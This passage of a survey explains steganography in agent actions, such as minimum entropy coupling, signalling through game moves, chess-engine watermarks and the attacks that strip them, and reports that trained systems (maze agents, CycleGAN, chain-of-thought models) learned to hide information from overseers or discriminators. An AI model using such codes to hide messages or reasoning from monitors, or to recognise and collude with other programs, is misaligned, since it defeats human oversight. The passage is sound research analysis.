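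Some information could still get through at 50% noise. If the random action is equally likely to be either of the two, that much noise reverses one action in four. An ideal error-correcting code could then carry up to 0.19 bits per action, compared with 0.83 bits at 5% noise. An overseer who relies on noise as a defence would therefore have to allow for better codes than MEME.

In these tests, the method treated every image as equally likely. In text, some words are much more likely than others. The 2024 paper extends MEME to such messages and uses Cartpole and Pong to send text generated by GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-2 chose each token, a word or part of a word, from the 50 most likely, so a token carried at most 5.6 bits. A code that treats all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens as equally likely needs 15.6 bits per token. The policies achieved perfect scores in all 100 games, and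 Sokota and colleagues found that using GPT-2's probabilities made the encoding substantially more efficient. *Minimum Entropy Coupling with Bottleneck* (2024) extends the game to a sender that learns of the message only through a link of limited capacity.

### The same table as a proof of perfect hiding

A coupling leaves the probability of every trajectory unchanged, so it also meets Cachin's standard for perfect hiding, which requires the outputs with and without a payload to have identical distributions. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, proved that couplings and perfectly secure methods are equivalent. Any coupling gives a perfectly secure method because its column totals are the cover distribution. Conversely, any perfectly secure method defines a table of payloads and outputs with the correct totals,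 which is a coupling. By the same formula for mutual information as before, the perfectly secure methods that carry the most information are exactly the minimum entropy couplings.

The proof assumes that the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender encrypts the payload with this key, as in the one-time pad, so that every string of bits is equally likely. The sender then couples the encrypted bits with the cover. The receiver works out the encrypted bits from the output and decrypts them.

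MEME alone has no such protection, because an overseer who knows the policy and the method can decode the message just as the receiver does. For example, Sokota and colleagues sent an image of a yin-yang symbol. Innocent play would decode to a random pattern of dots, so an overseer who saw the symbol would know that somebody had sent a message. If the image were encrypted first, the message and innocent play would both decode to random dots.

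Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested the coupling method on realistic covers by hiding 80-bit random strings in the output of GPT-2, a speech generator and an image generator. The measured divergence from normal output was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while that of three earlier methods was generally many orders of magnitude larger. With its largest block size, the coupling method also carried more bits per unit of entropy than the others on all three generators. Fewer than one in a million bits were decoded incorrectly.

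The paper gives the capacity of a 30-second synthetic voicemail as 225 kilobytes. The unit should probably be kilobits, because the speech generator's reported entropy of 0.35 bits per sample, at 24,000 samples a second, allows only about 252 kilobits.

Later papers accept the guarantee but point to practical weaknesses. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the method preserves the original probabilities exactly but makes some decoding errors and is slow when each choice is from a whole vocabulary of tokens. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) adds that approximate couplings waste capacity. It puts the best available approximation at one bit from the optimum, although the 0.53-bit result had already improved on this.

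Perfect hiding also requires the output to reach the receiver unaltered, so the proof covers only a passive overseer. The sender must also know the exact distribution of innocent covers, which can change with time and context. For text, the guarantee is that nobody can tell a model's output with a payload from the same model's output without one. In Scientific American's *AI Could Smuggle Secret Messages in Memes* (2023), Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that an observer might still notice that a machine wrote the text.

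A game agent satisfies the second condition if its ordinary policy is already random enough. But if the agent has always taken the best action, the first step of MEME changes its behaviour before the agent sends anything. An overseer who expects action 1 every time will know that something has changed after seeing action 2 once.

### When the receiver sees only the results

So far the receiver has seen every action, but in practice an observer may see where a robot is without seeing the commands it received. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Wu, Chen and Gündüz, 2025) studies a receiver that sees only the sequence of states. The environment is then a noisy channel between the agent and the receiver, because the same action can lead to different states and different actions can lead to the same state.

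They derive the channel's capacity, in bits per step, for a process that runs indefinitely:

C = max I(A; S⁺|S) = max [H(S⁺|S) − H(S⁺|S, A)]

Here S is the current state, A the action and S⁺ the next state, and the maximum is over policies. The first entropy is the receiver's uncertainty about the next state. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the receiver knew the action, so it comes from the environment alone. If two actions always lead to the same next state, choosing between them conveys nothing, even if the action entropy is high.

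A policy that depends only on the current state is enough to reach capacity here. The sender still has to choose its actions according to the message, but the overall frequencies of those actions can follow such a policy. Wu and colleagues call this result surprising. Channels with memory usually require formulas that involve the entire past.

One of their test games, Lucky Wheel, is simple enough to work out by hand. A wheel has three regions, worth 5, −5 and 0 points per step. The player tries to turn it clockwise or anticlockwise, and it moves one region in that direction 80% of the time and otherwise stays put. The receiver learns the player's choice only when the wheel moves, and so gets 80% of the action entropy.

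The best policy avoids the −5 region and alternates between the other two, for an average of 2.5 points per step. Suppose the player sometimes turns the wheel the other way, equally often in every region:

| How often the player turns the "wrong" way | Average reward per step | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.50 | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 2.44 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 1.91 | 0.38 |
| 25% | 1.14 | 0.65 |
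| 50% | 0 | 0.80 |

Making wrong turns 10% of the time instead of never loses 0.59 points and gains 0.38 bits. Going from 25% to 50% loses nearly twice as many points and gains only 0.15 bits. A policy that made its wrong turns mainly where they lost the fewest points might do better.

Wu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Let C(V) be the highest capacity available to a sender that must keep its average reward at V or above. They show that C(V) is concave, meaning its graph never bends upwards. The proof describes each policy by the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Averaging these shares for two policies gives a policy whose reward is exactly halfway between theirs and whose information rate is at least halfway. A sender that starts from the highest-reward policy therefore gains the most bits per point of reward it gives up at the beginning,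 and fewer as it gives up more.

The same description makes C(V) a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve when the game is small. The solution gives a limit for very long codes, but not a code itself. Wu and colleagues trained a system called Act2Comm to produce one. One neural network turns the message and the events so far into a rule that gives an action for each state, and a second network decodes the message from the states. The training objective combines decoding errors with the distance from a chosen target policy, and a weight sets the balance between them. A third network, used only in training, estimates how changes in the rule would affect decoding, because the game provides no gradients.

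One test of Act2Comm used "Catch the Ball", a game in which a ball falls through a 3 × 3 grid and the player moves a board to catch it. The game has 27 states and three actions, and each ball is worth 5 points if caught and −5 if missed. When the board always moved as the player intended, Act2Comm sent one bit every five steps without error, while the average reward fell from 1.66 to 1.5 per step. It could keep the reward at 1.6 with one wrong bit in 10,000. Since a new ball appears every three steps, a reward of 1.5 means missing about one ball in 20, and 1.6 means missing about one in 50.

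Some of that loss seems to come from the coding scheme rather than the game. Under the rules Wu and colleagues describe, the board can cross the grid in the two steps a ball takes to reach the bottom. The player can therefore move the board either way, or leave it still, just as a ball lands and still catch the next one. This choice alone could carry one bit every three steps without hurting performance. When the board failed to move 20% of the time, Act2Comm had to send information more slowly to be equally reliable.

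Lucky Wheel shows a similar gap between the code's rate and the limit. The best policy always makes the same choice in a given region, and a system trained to copy it closely got half the bits wrong, no better than guessing. Wu and colleagues then used a target policy that chose between the two directions with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Act2Comm sent one bit every five steps with an error rate of about 0.3% and almost no loss of reward relative to the target. Such a policy has a capacity of about 0.7 bits per step, more than three times that rate, although short messages like those in the tests cannot be expected to reach it.

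Signalling reduced performance much more in a third game, in which a robot collects goods on a 4 × 4 grid and sometimes takes an unintended extra step. Sending one bit every five steps without error lowered the robot's average reward from 0.753 to 0.45, a drop of 40%.

In some tasks no signal is free. Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, analysed machines that a controller adjusts continuously to keep them near a target, with a cost that grows with the square of the error. If both sides see the state exactly, the best way to communicate is to calculate the ideal adjustment and add a small random-looking signal to it. In the simplest version, with one dimension and no charge for the adjustments themselves, the capacity comes to

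C = ½ log₂(1 + ΔJ/J\*)

where J\* is the lowest possible average cost and ΔJ the extra cost that the controller accepts. There is only one ideal adjustment at each moment, so the capacity is zero when ΔJ is zero. A 10% increase in cost buys about 0.07 bits per step, or one bit every 15 steps.

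## Can a chess engine carry a hidden mark in its moves?

Hiding data in chess moves is difficult because anyone can run a free engine, a program that analyses positions and picks moves, over the record of a game and see how good each move was. The sender therefore has to play plausibly as well as obey the rules.

### Legal but absurd games

*Hiding messages in chess games* (Stanley, 2018) describes Chess-steg, a program that hides text in legal chess moves without considering whether they are good. It turns the text into one large whole number. At each turn, it lists the legal moves in a fixed order, divides the number by how many moves there are, and plays the move whose place in the list matches the remainder. The quotient becomes the number for the next turn. When the quotient reaches zero, the player whose turn it is resigns.

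The letters "JS", for example, become the number 86,858. White has 20 legal first moves, and dividing by 20 gives 4,342 with a remainder of 18. Counting from zero, move 18 on the list of legal moves is h3, a one-square pawn move. Black also has 20 legal moves, and dividing 4,342 by 20 gives 217 with a remainder of 2, which selects the knight move Nf6. White now has 19 legal moves, and dividing 217 by 19 gives 11 with a remainder of 8, so White plays move 8. Black then plays move 11 on its list, which completes the message. The receiver replays the game, lists the legal moves at each turn and does the arithmetic in reverse.

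Stanley reports that each turn typically carries about 4 bits. His sample text, "Hello, world!", takes 11 moves by each side, or 4.7 bits per turn. The game looks ridiculous. For three turns in a row, White leaves its queen where a bishop can take it, and Black never does. Encrypting the text first would stop outsiders from reading it but would not improve the chess, because encrypted bits look random and would select legal moves more or less at random.

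Stanley's remedy is to choose only among moves that an engine does not rate as blunders. The web version of the program, Stanley's *Chess Steganography*, has a mode that does this with a small engine, which makes the games longer. Because checkmate would end the game before the message was complete, the program has to play sensibly yet miss every chance to win. A variant, Stanley's *One-sided Chess Steganography*, hides data in only one player's moves. The sender can then play against a stranger who knows nothing about the hidden data, but the games take about twice as long, and the stranger may win before the sender has finished.

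### Choosing among reasonable moves

In 2006, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues published a method that hides data in a player's choice between stronger and weaker moves. As Ou and Chen (2014) explain in *A steganographic method based on tetris games*, a search program scores and ranks the available moves, and the player sends the number *i* by playing the *i*-th best. The prototype, *StegoGO*, works with the board game Go and uses the free program GNU Go. It can hide data in a new or existing game.

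*Judge Dee and Go Steganography* (Shotwell, 2010) describes a prototype that encodes 3 bits at a time by choosing among eight moves. A Go board has 361 points, so an unrestricted first move could carry about 8.5 bits. The method encodes 5.5 fewer bits than that to keep the play respectable.

If the payload is random, the best of the eight moves comes up only one time in eight. Ou and Chen object that such games may look abnormal, but Shotwell thought slightly wrong moves would pass unnoticed among the thousands of games on internet servers. Early in a game, the eighth-best move may be almost as good as the best. But when only one move saves a large group of stones, seven out of eight payloads select a move that loses the group.

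Ou and Chen avoided the difficulty by hiding data in the order of the falling pieces in Tetris. Chess moves are expected to be good, but Tetris normally draws each piece at random from seven shapes. A piece can therefore carry up to 2.8 bits, and a scrambled payload produces a sequence like any other.

*Generative Steganography Based on the Construction of Chinese Chess Record* (2025) describes a program that varies the number of moves it chooses from according to the position. A neural network that learned Chinese chess by playing against itself gives each legal move a probability. If one move has at least 80%, the program plays it and encodes none of the payload. If the top move has between 30% and 80%, the program discards all moves below 1% and uses the payload to choose among the rest. Games carried 413 bits on average.

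Some of that capacity came from weak play. The researchers used the settings with the highest capacity they found that kept the average damage per move below 0.2, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). They also trained two networks to detect games carrying a payload, and neither did better than chance. But these networks examined pictures of the board, which do not show how often the program passes over its top-rated move.

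A record of the moves could show that a program is hiding a signal. Suppose the network gives four moves probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. A program that followed these probabilities would have an action entropy of 1.26 bits. The steganographic program sends two bits by playing each move a quarter of the time, so it plays the most likely move in 25% of such positions instead of 70%. By Cachin's measure, the two distributions diverge by 0.74 bits per move, and an overseer with the same network could notice the difference within a few dozen moves. Encoding the message with a minimum entropy coupling would send fewer bits per move but leave the move frequencies unchanged.

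The Chinese chess researchers also point out that a near-perfect program, almost certain of the best move every time, would have no room for data. In *Covert Channels in Combinatorial Games*, Ritchey and Rego (2012) found that some capacity remained in tic-tac-toe even when they required perfect play. The two claims are compatible because a position can have several equally good moves. Tic-tac-toe is a draw if neither player errs, and all nine opening moves preserve the draw, so a perfect player can send 3.2 bits with the first move alone. Perfect play leaves no room for data only where a single move is best or where the player always breaks ties the same way.

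### Green moves and red moves

A mark that only identifies the program needs to carry much less information than a message. *Watermarking Game-Playing Agents in Perfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Kim, Fang and Sandholm, 2026) adapts a 2023 method for marking text from language models to create such a mark for chess engines. It is meant to detect online players who secretly use an engine and companies that copy one.

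Engines measure how good a move is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The watermark changes the choice of move in five steps:

1. The engine estimates the value of each legal move.
2. The program computes a hash of the position, which is a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same position, and uses it to start a random-number generator.
3. The generator splits the legal moves into a green list, which gets a share γ of them, and a red list, which gets the rest.
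4. The program adds δ to the value of every green move and subtracts γδ/(1 − γ) from the value of every red one.
5. It plays the move with the highest adjusted value.

The subtraction in step 4 makes the adjustments average zero. In the main tests, γ was 0.25 and δ was 0.5 centipawns, so a green move gained 0.5 and a red move lost about 0.17. Suppose the engine scores a red move and a green move at 31 centipawns each, and another green move at 30. The adjusted scores are 30.83, 31.5 and 30.5, so the engine plays the green move that scored 31. If that move were unavailable, it would play the red one, because 30.83 is higher than 30.5.

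Engines usually report evaluations in whole centipawns. This setting shifts a green move relative to a red one by only 0.67 centipawns, so a watermark that used the reported evaluations could only break ties.

Each new position gets new lists, so the marked engine doesn't favour any kind of move overall. The program hashes the position instead of the previous move, so a cheat can't get a recommendation based on different lists by reaching the same position through a different order of moves. Anyone can check a game for the mark unless the program adds a secret key to the hash, in which case only people with the key can work out the colours.

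### Counting the green moves

To detect the mark, one recomputes the lists for every position in which the suspect moved and counts the green moves. A player who knows nothing of the lists should play a green move with a frequency of about γ. The test measures how far the count exceeds this:

z = (n_G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

n is the number of moves, and n_G is the number of green ones. The numerator is the surplus of green moves, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count, or how much it typically varies by chance. Kim and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which a player without the lists exceeds by luck about 3 times in 100,000.

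Suppose 20 of a player's 40 moves are green. With γ = 0.25, the expected number is 10 and the standard deviation is √7.5, or about 2.74, so z is about 3.7, just short of the threshold. If 63 of 160 moves are green, the share is lower, at 39% rather than 50%, but the expected number is 40 and the standard deviation is about 5.5, so z is about 4.2. A weak mark can therefore become detectable over several games.

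The quoted error rate is too low for short records. With 40 moves, z passes 4 at 21 green moves, and the exact probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 1 in 5,700. Even at the quoted rate, a website checking a million honest players once each would expect about 30 false accusations.

The formula also assumes that the colours of different moves are independent, which isn't true when positions repeat. A player who starts every game with the same ten moves gets the same ten colours every time. If six of them are green, 20 games will contain 120 green opening moves out of 200, which gives a z of 11. A good detector would count each position only once.

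### How much strength can the mark cost?

The loss on any one move has a simple upper limit. The engine loses something only when the best move is red and it plays a green one instead. Call their original values u_r and u_g. The green move must have won after the adjustment, so

u_g + δ ≥ u_r − γδ/(1 − γ)

and therefore

u_r − u_g ≤ δ(1 + γ/(1 − γ))

Over n moves, the total loss L cannot exceed n times this amount:

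L ≤ nδ(1 + γ/(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.25 and δ = 0.5, the loss is at most 0.67 centipawns per move, or about 27 centipawns (roughly a quarter of a pawn) over 40 moves. Only green moves can lose anything, so a 40-move game with 20 green moves loses at most half of that. It would lose that much only if every green move replaced a red move that was better by the full 0.67 centipawns.

This proof assumes the engine's evaluations are correct. In practice they are estimates, and Kim and colleagues argue that the errors in those estimates can be much larger than anything the watermark adds. The proof also assumes that the opponent does not adapt to the marked engine, a weakness that two of the three researchers raised in a later paper.

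### Tests on six engines

Kim and colleagues added the watermark to six engines and had each play 100 games against its unmarked original. The games began from positions eight moves into an opening, and each engine had 60 seconds for 40 moves. The table gives the difference in Elo, the rating scale used in chess, with its margin of error. A negative number means the marked engine did worse.

| Engine | Elo difference | z, unmarked | z, marked | Single-game AUC |
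|---|---|---|---|---|
| asmFish | −10 ± 55 | −2.1 | 22.9 | 0.79 |
| Dragon | +10 ± 48 | 0.2 | 47.0 | 0.79 |
| Ethereal | −10 ± 53 | −0.9 | 33.4 | 0.78 |
| PlentyChess | −7 ± 33 | 0.3 | 19.4 | 0.72 |
| Stash | −21 ± 44 | 0.0 | 28.8 | 0.79 |
| Stockfish | +24 ± 31 | 0.9 | 28.8 | 0.77 |

None of the differences in strength exceeds its margin of error. Marked Stockfish finished 24 points ahead, with 14 wins, 7 losses and 79 draws, but luck could easily explain that lead. The tests also can't rule out a small loss of strength, because a drop of 10 or 20 points would easily go unnoticed in a match of 100 games.

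The mark passed the detection threshold in Dragon's first game, by the end of the second game for asmFish and Stockfish, and after four, eight and nine games for the other three engines.

A single game is often not enough to detect the mark. The last column gives the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, which equals the probability that a random marked game has a higher z than a random unmarked one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1, so values between 0.7 and 0.8 are too low to prove that any one game is marked.

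These values are surprisingly low given the totals. If all 100 games had been equally long and well marked, Stockfish's total of 28.8 would mean an average z of 2.9 per game, and the AUC would be about 0.98. The measured AUC was 0.77, so much of the evidence must have come from a minority of games. Long, drawn endgames are a likely source, because many moves in them have exactly the same evaluation.

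Kim and colleagues then varied the settings with Stockfish. A larger δ makes the mark stronger and the possible loss greater:

| δ, in centipawns | Largest possible loss per move | Elo difference | Single-game AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | +24 ± 31 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.3 | +10 ± 33 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2.7 | +17 ± 30 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 6.7 | −24 ± 39 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 13.3 | −89 ± 42 | 0.96 |

At δ = 10, the marked engine was clearly weaker, with 7 wins, 32 losses and 61 draws. Kim and colleagues considered δ = 0.5 ideal, but δ = 2 gave noticeably better detection without a measurable loss of strength, so website operators worried about cheating might prefer it.

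The size of the green list also affects how detectable the mark is. With δ at 0.5, a γ of 0.25 gave the highest z after 100 games. When only a tenth of the moves were green, z fell to 7.9, presumably because the good moves seldom included a green one. When nine tenths were green, z reached only 2.1, since even an engine that played nothing but green moves would play only slightly more of them than an unmarked engine.

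### Forced moves and sharp positions

The watermark works only where several moves are almost equally good. If the opponent has just taken the engine's queen and only one move takes the opponent's queen in return, that move may be 900 centipawns better than the next best. No tested setting could shift the choice by more than 13.3 centipawns. The mark therefore disappears in such positions, which is desirable because any other move would lose the game.

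Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, studied the gap between the best and second-best moves. He modelled the probability that a player picks the better one as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ is the gap and Δ₀ describes how finely the player can judge moves. He put Δ₀ at about 10 centipawns for experts and 100 for beginners. For an expert with a gap of 5 centipawns, p is 62%, and the choice has an entropy of 0.96 bits. With a gap of 50, p is 99.3%, and the entropy is only 0.06 bits.

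In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, about 64% of positions were within one pawn of equality. Barthelemy found that experts faced the most uncertainty, by his measure, in these balanced positions, and he attributed this to the larger number of viable moves. But a contributor to the forum thread *Clone detection test* wrote that in most positions that arise in games, one move is significantly better than the others, which would leave little choice of move.

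Even so, the open choices add up over a game. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) measured the variety in 100,000 games between copies of Stockfish, which can add a random bias to the scores of slightly weaker moves. After White's tenth move, the positions had an entropy of 16.6 bits, or about 0.87 bits for each of the 19 turns. The true figure may be higher, because almost every game had reached a different position and an estimate from 100,000 games cannot exceed 16.61 bits. This variety depends on the randomisation, and a version of the engine that always plays its top choice would have far less action entropy.

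### Can a cheat remove the mark?

Someone who copies marked text can reword it later, but a chess player can only try to avoid the mark during the game, because the opponent sees and records each move.

A cheat might use the engine only for difficult moves, which would make detection much slower. If half of the engine's moves are green, a player who always uses it reaches z = 4 after 48 moves. A player who uses it for one move in five plays green moves 30% of the time and needs about 1,200 moves, or 30 games of 40 moves, to reach the same score. Kim and colleagues are right that the mark will still become detectable eventually, but a cheat who changes accounts often enough could avoid detection.

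A cheat could also ask for the engine's evaluations and choose among its best moves at random. This would avoid the adjustment if the engine reported its original values, so Kim and colleagues mark the reported evaluations as well. The best moves by the adjusted values are still green more often than chance. Kim and colleagues also keep the key secret, since a user who knew the colours and δ could subtract the adjustments.

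A cheat could also show the engine a slightly altered position, such as one with an unimportant pawn moved one square. This changes the hash and therefore the colours, but the recommended move may still be good in the real game. Kim and colleagues consider this risky because small changes can matter a lot in chess. They suggest countering it with a hash that gives similar positions the same value, but they did not test the attack or the remedy.

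They also hope that the mark would survive if someone trained a new engine on a marked engine's games, as watermarks in text can. That seems less likely in chess. The text watermark bases its lists on the preceding token, so the same patterns recur and a new model can learn them. Chess positions rarely repeat after the opening, and a new engine cannot guess which moves the mark favours in a position it has never seen.

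### Games with hidden cards

In chess, both players see the whole board, and an engine can play the move with the highest value. In poker, opponents would soon notice if a player bet only with strong cards, so good strategies mix their actions at random. Adjusting the values and always choosing the highest would destroy that mixture.

In *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) add the mark during training instead. Their program learns by playing a game repeatedly and shifting towards actions that would have earned more. Before each update, it slightly raises the earnings counted for green actions and slightly lowers those for red ones. The finished strategy still mixes its actions but slightly favours green ones.

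They tested this on the card game Goofspiel and a small version of Battleship. With the two more advanced learning methods, the mark's z-score passed 4 after 63 to 112 actions. They also measured exploitability, roughly how much an ideally prepared opponent could gain. This measure addresses the weakness in the chess proof. With one method, exploitability roughly quadrupled in Goofspiel and tripled in Battleship, though from very low levels. With the other, it did not change in Goofspiel and rose by a fifth in Battleship. The marked strategies did no worse than usual against their unmarked originals.

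Whether a player can mark its moves without playing any worse depends on the game. Kim and Sandholm note that some games have only one equilibrium. In such a game the player can't add a mark this way, just as it can't when a chess move is forced.

### Recognition without a message

Two programs that share the key can use the mark to recognise each other, as the Southampton programs did with their opening moves in the prisoner's dilemma. Marked chess engines may need several games to do this, whereas the Southampton programs needed only a few moves. But the chess mark has a much smaller drawback, because it barely weakens an engine's play against opponents without the key. In a long series of games, two programs that had recognised each other could start to arrange draws or let one of them win.

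The engines in the study only carried a mark that the researchers had added. They had no code for detecting it in an opponent or reacting to it. A sender could turn the mark into a message by switching between keys. A choice among eight keys would convey 3 bits, but the receiver might have to watch several games to learn which key was in use. Chess-steg sends more than 3 bits in one turn, but the resulting play is absurd.

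Nobody appears to have published evidence that an unmodified chess or Go engine signals to another program. Kim and colleagues ran a limited check by also looking for the mark in the moves of the original engines. Over 100 games per engine, z ranged from −2.14 to 0.89. With six engines, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one would land as far from zero as −2.14, so these results look like chance. They show only that the engines did not follow this particular code, because the test would not have detected any other.

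Unmodified engines can still be recognisable from their moves. In *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections*, Hair notes the general assumption that unrelated engines tend to choose different moves when several are good, partly because they evaluate positions differently. Human players also have distinctive habits. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) trained a model that, given 100 of a player's games with the openings removed, could pick the right player out of 2,844 86% of the time. The players had not agreed on a code or tried to identify themselves. A program that knew another program's habits could likewise recognise it without a watermark.

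Ordinary chess also gives an engine little incentive to develop a code. Both players see the same board, and whatever helps one hurts the other, so training does not reward an engine for informing its opponent. To test whether signalling can arise without anyone designing it, researchers need a system that performs better when one part passes information to another.

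## Do trained systems learn to hide information, and must they be told to?

Several trained systems have learned to hide information, some without being told to. The experiments differ mainly in how directly the training rewarded hiding. Researchers rewarded agents for sending a secret bit in some experiments, and in others rewarded only an ordinary task that hiding turned out to help with. The second kind of result matters more for systems that companies train for everyday work.

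### One bit per path through a maze

In *Steganography in Game Actions*, Chang and Echizen (2024) explicitly rewarded agents for signalling. They generated 100 mazes on 8 × 8 grids, each with 8 to 16 obstacles. An agent must get from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, and the shortest route is always 14 steps. For each maze, they trained one signalling agent for 0, another for 1, and an ordinary agent for comparison. To send a bit, the sender has the matching agent run the maze. The receiver, a neural network called the observer, is given the whole path and identifies which agent took it.

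The signalling agents learned from five rewards and penalties:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent takes a step | −0.04 |
| It returns to a square it has already visited | −0.25 |
| It runs into an obstacle or the edge | −0.75 |
| It reaches the goal | +1 |
| The observer identifies it correctly | +1 |

Identification earns as many points as reaching the goal, and a short detour loses few. A path between two fixed squares can only grow by an even number of steps, so the smallest detour adds two steps and loses 0.08 points, plus a little more for the delay.

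The agents hardly needed detours. An empty 8 × 8 grid has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, enough to encode more than 11 bits. Encoding one bit requires only two routes. The two signalling agents averaged 14.00 and 14.06 steps, compared with 14.00 for the ordinary agent. They completed 99 and 98 of the 100 mazes. The observer identified 96% of the first agent's completed paths and 93% of the second's. At these error rates, a path carries about 0.7 bits.

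After training, each agent always takes the action it rates highest, so it follows the same path every time it runs a given maze. Sending the same bit again in that maze would therefore repeat any error.

Sender and receiver share a key made up of training settings and random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates all its "random" choices. With this key, each can train identical agents and an identical observer without exchanging them. Schroeder de Witt observed that chance events in training can act as an accidental key, and here the researchers use them as one deliberately. In practice, the two training runs would have to match exactly, which differences in hardware or software can prevent.

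Chang and Echizen also trained a network to act as an eavesdropper and tell signalling paths from ordinary ones. They gave it the method but not the key, so it learned from signalling agents with other seeds. It classified 98% of its 200 training paths correctly but only 54.5% of 200 new ones, where guessing would get 50%. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in nine, so the network may have learned nothing useful. But the result is also compatible with a true accuracy of 60%, which would be enough to detect a sender from its paths through a hundred or so different mazes. A network trained on more than 200 examples might do better.

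An overseer who had watched the ordinary agent in the same maze could detect signalling much more easily, because that agent also takes one fixed path per maze. The two signalling paths must differ for the observer to tell them apart, so at least one must differ from the ordinary path. In one maze that Chang and Echizen illustrate, one signalling path matched the ordinary path exactly, so the overseer could detect signalling only when the agent sent the other value of the bit.

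To simulate an active overseer, they forced the agents to make random moves. When half of the moves were random, the paths nearly doubled in length, to about 27 steps, but the observer still identified 88% and 84% of them. It identified 85% and 77% when 80% of the moves were random, and only 64% and 62% when 90% were. At that last level, the ordinary agent failed to finish 19 mazes in 100, so this overseer would have to ruin the task to remove the signal. The signal probably survives because an agent that lands off course resumes its own policy from there, and a longer path gives the observer more of the agent's choices to read.

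The disturbance may have been milder than these percentages suggest. An agent that makes only one deliberate move in five should need roughly 70 steps to cover 14 squares, but the reported average was about 36.

If both agents take the same path, either one can make both of them recognisable by switching to another, so signalling is fairly easy for agents to discover once training rewards recognition. Chang and Echizen compare the agents' situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by cooperating but a hunter who cooperates alone gets nothing. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because here one agent can achieve recognition for both by changing its path alone.

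### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN learned to hide information although nobody rewarded it for doing so. This image-translation program, which Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017, turns pictures of one kind into pictures of another, such as aerial photographs into maps. Its two main networks train together. Network F turns a photograph *x* into a map F(x), and network G turns a map *y* into a photograph G(y).

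The training photographs and maps do not come in matching pairs, so there is no correct map with which to compare F(x). Training makes two demands instead. The generated images must look real to two further networks, called discriminators, which learn to tell generated images from genuine ones. And an image that goes through both networks must come back nearly unchanged. The cycle-consistency loss measures any failure to do so:

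‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The first term is the difference between a photograph and its reconstruction from the map, and the second is the equivalent difference for a map. The designers hoped this would force F to preserve the photograph's content, so that a road in the photograph would become a road on the map.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a program called CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps to turn photographs into maps and back again. A normal map could not restore all of a photograph's details, because many photographs, with different roof colours and trees in different places, correspond to the same map. But when CycleGAN was given new photographs, it recovered these details from the maps it had made. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed solid grey there, but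 the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places.

The map still contained the missing details. When Chu and colleagues increased its local contrast, a fine texture appeared in areas that had looked blank. The same treatment did not reveal this extra signal in a genuine map.

They then added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, did nearly as much damage as any stronger noise. Smooth noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, did very little damage. The information about the photograph therefore lay mostly in faint differences between neighbouring pixels, and the broad shapes that people read as the map contributed little. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

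Another test showed that the code for one detail can be added to the code for another. The researchers pasted a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, ran F on the edited version, and recorded how the map changed. They then repeated this with a tree in a different place. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws. The change for one tree spread far beyond the tree's location, but G could still draw the tree after the researchers removed the distant part. Adding the change to a different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code depends on the surrounding image.

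The two training objectives explain why F hides the details. Drawing the black dots visibly could let the discriminator identify the map as a fake, and leaving them out would raise the cycle-consistency loss. A texture too faint to affect the discriminator's output avoids both problems. The discriminator therefore serves partly as an overseer, although its designers only wanted realistic maps.

### What does not carry over to separate agents

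Joint training makes such a code easy to find. After each attempt, the training procedure calculates how a small change in each pixel of the map would affect the reconstruction error. It carries this calculation backwards through G, the receiver, and into F, the sender. The same training step can therefore correct F's message pixel by pixel and make G better at decoding it.

Chu and colleagues saw signs of this cooperation when they ran adversarial attacks on G. They could start from almost any map and calculate a faint change that made G produce a photograph of their choice. The change needed became smaller as training went on, which suggests that G was learning to respond to fainter signals.

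Two game-playing agents don't get corrections like these. A move is a choice between separate options, and an agent normally learns only how much reward followed. In the maze, the observer contributed a single reward for the path. An agent that starts without a code can also get stuck in the babbling equilibrium described earlier.

G also receives F's map with every brightness level intact, while an overseer might compress or redraw it. G learned the code by training alongside F, which a map-to-photograph network trained by someone else could not have done.

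The incentive does carry over to other systems. If one part of a system benefits from information that another part may not display openly, training can find a less visible way to pass it on. Chu and colleagues advise caution with any training objective that chains networks together. They propose giving the map another channel where F could store the extra details openly, which would reduce the need to hide them. Other researchers have since used the effect deliberately. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes a hiding scheme that uses CycleGAN to generate a cover image and later recover what it came from.

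### Penalised words come back as a code

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model reads its earlier text as it continues, so it acts as both sender and receiver. Developers can inspect this text for signs of bad intentions. They may also want to train away wording that users or regulators dislike.

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, tested what happens when they do. "Process supervision" means rewarding or penalising the reasoning as well as the final answer. The basic reward was

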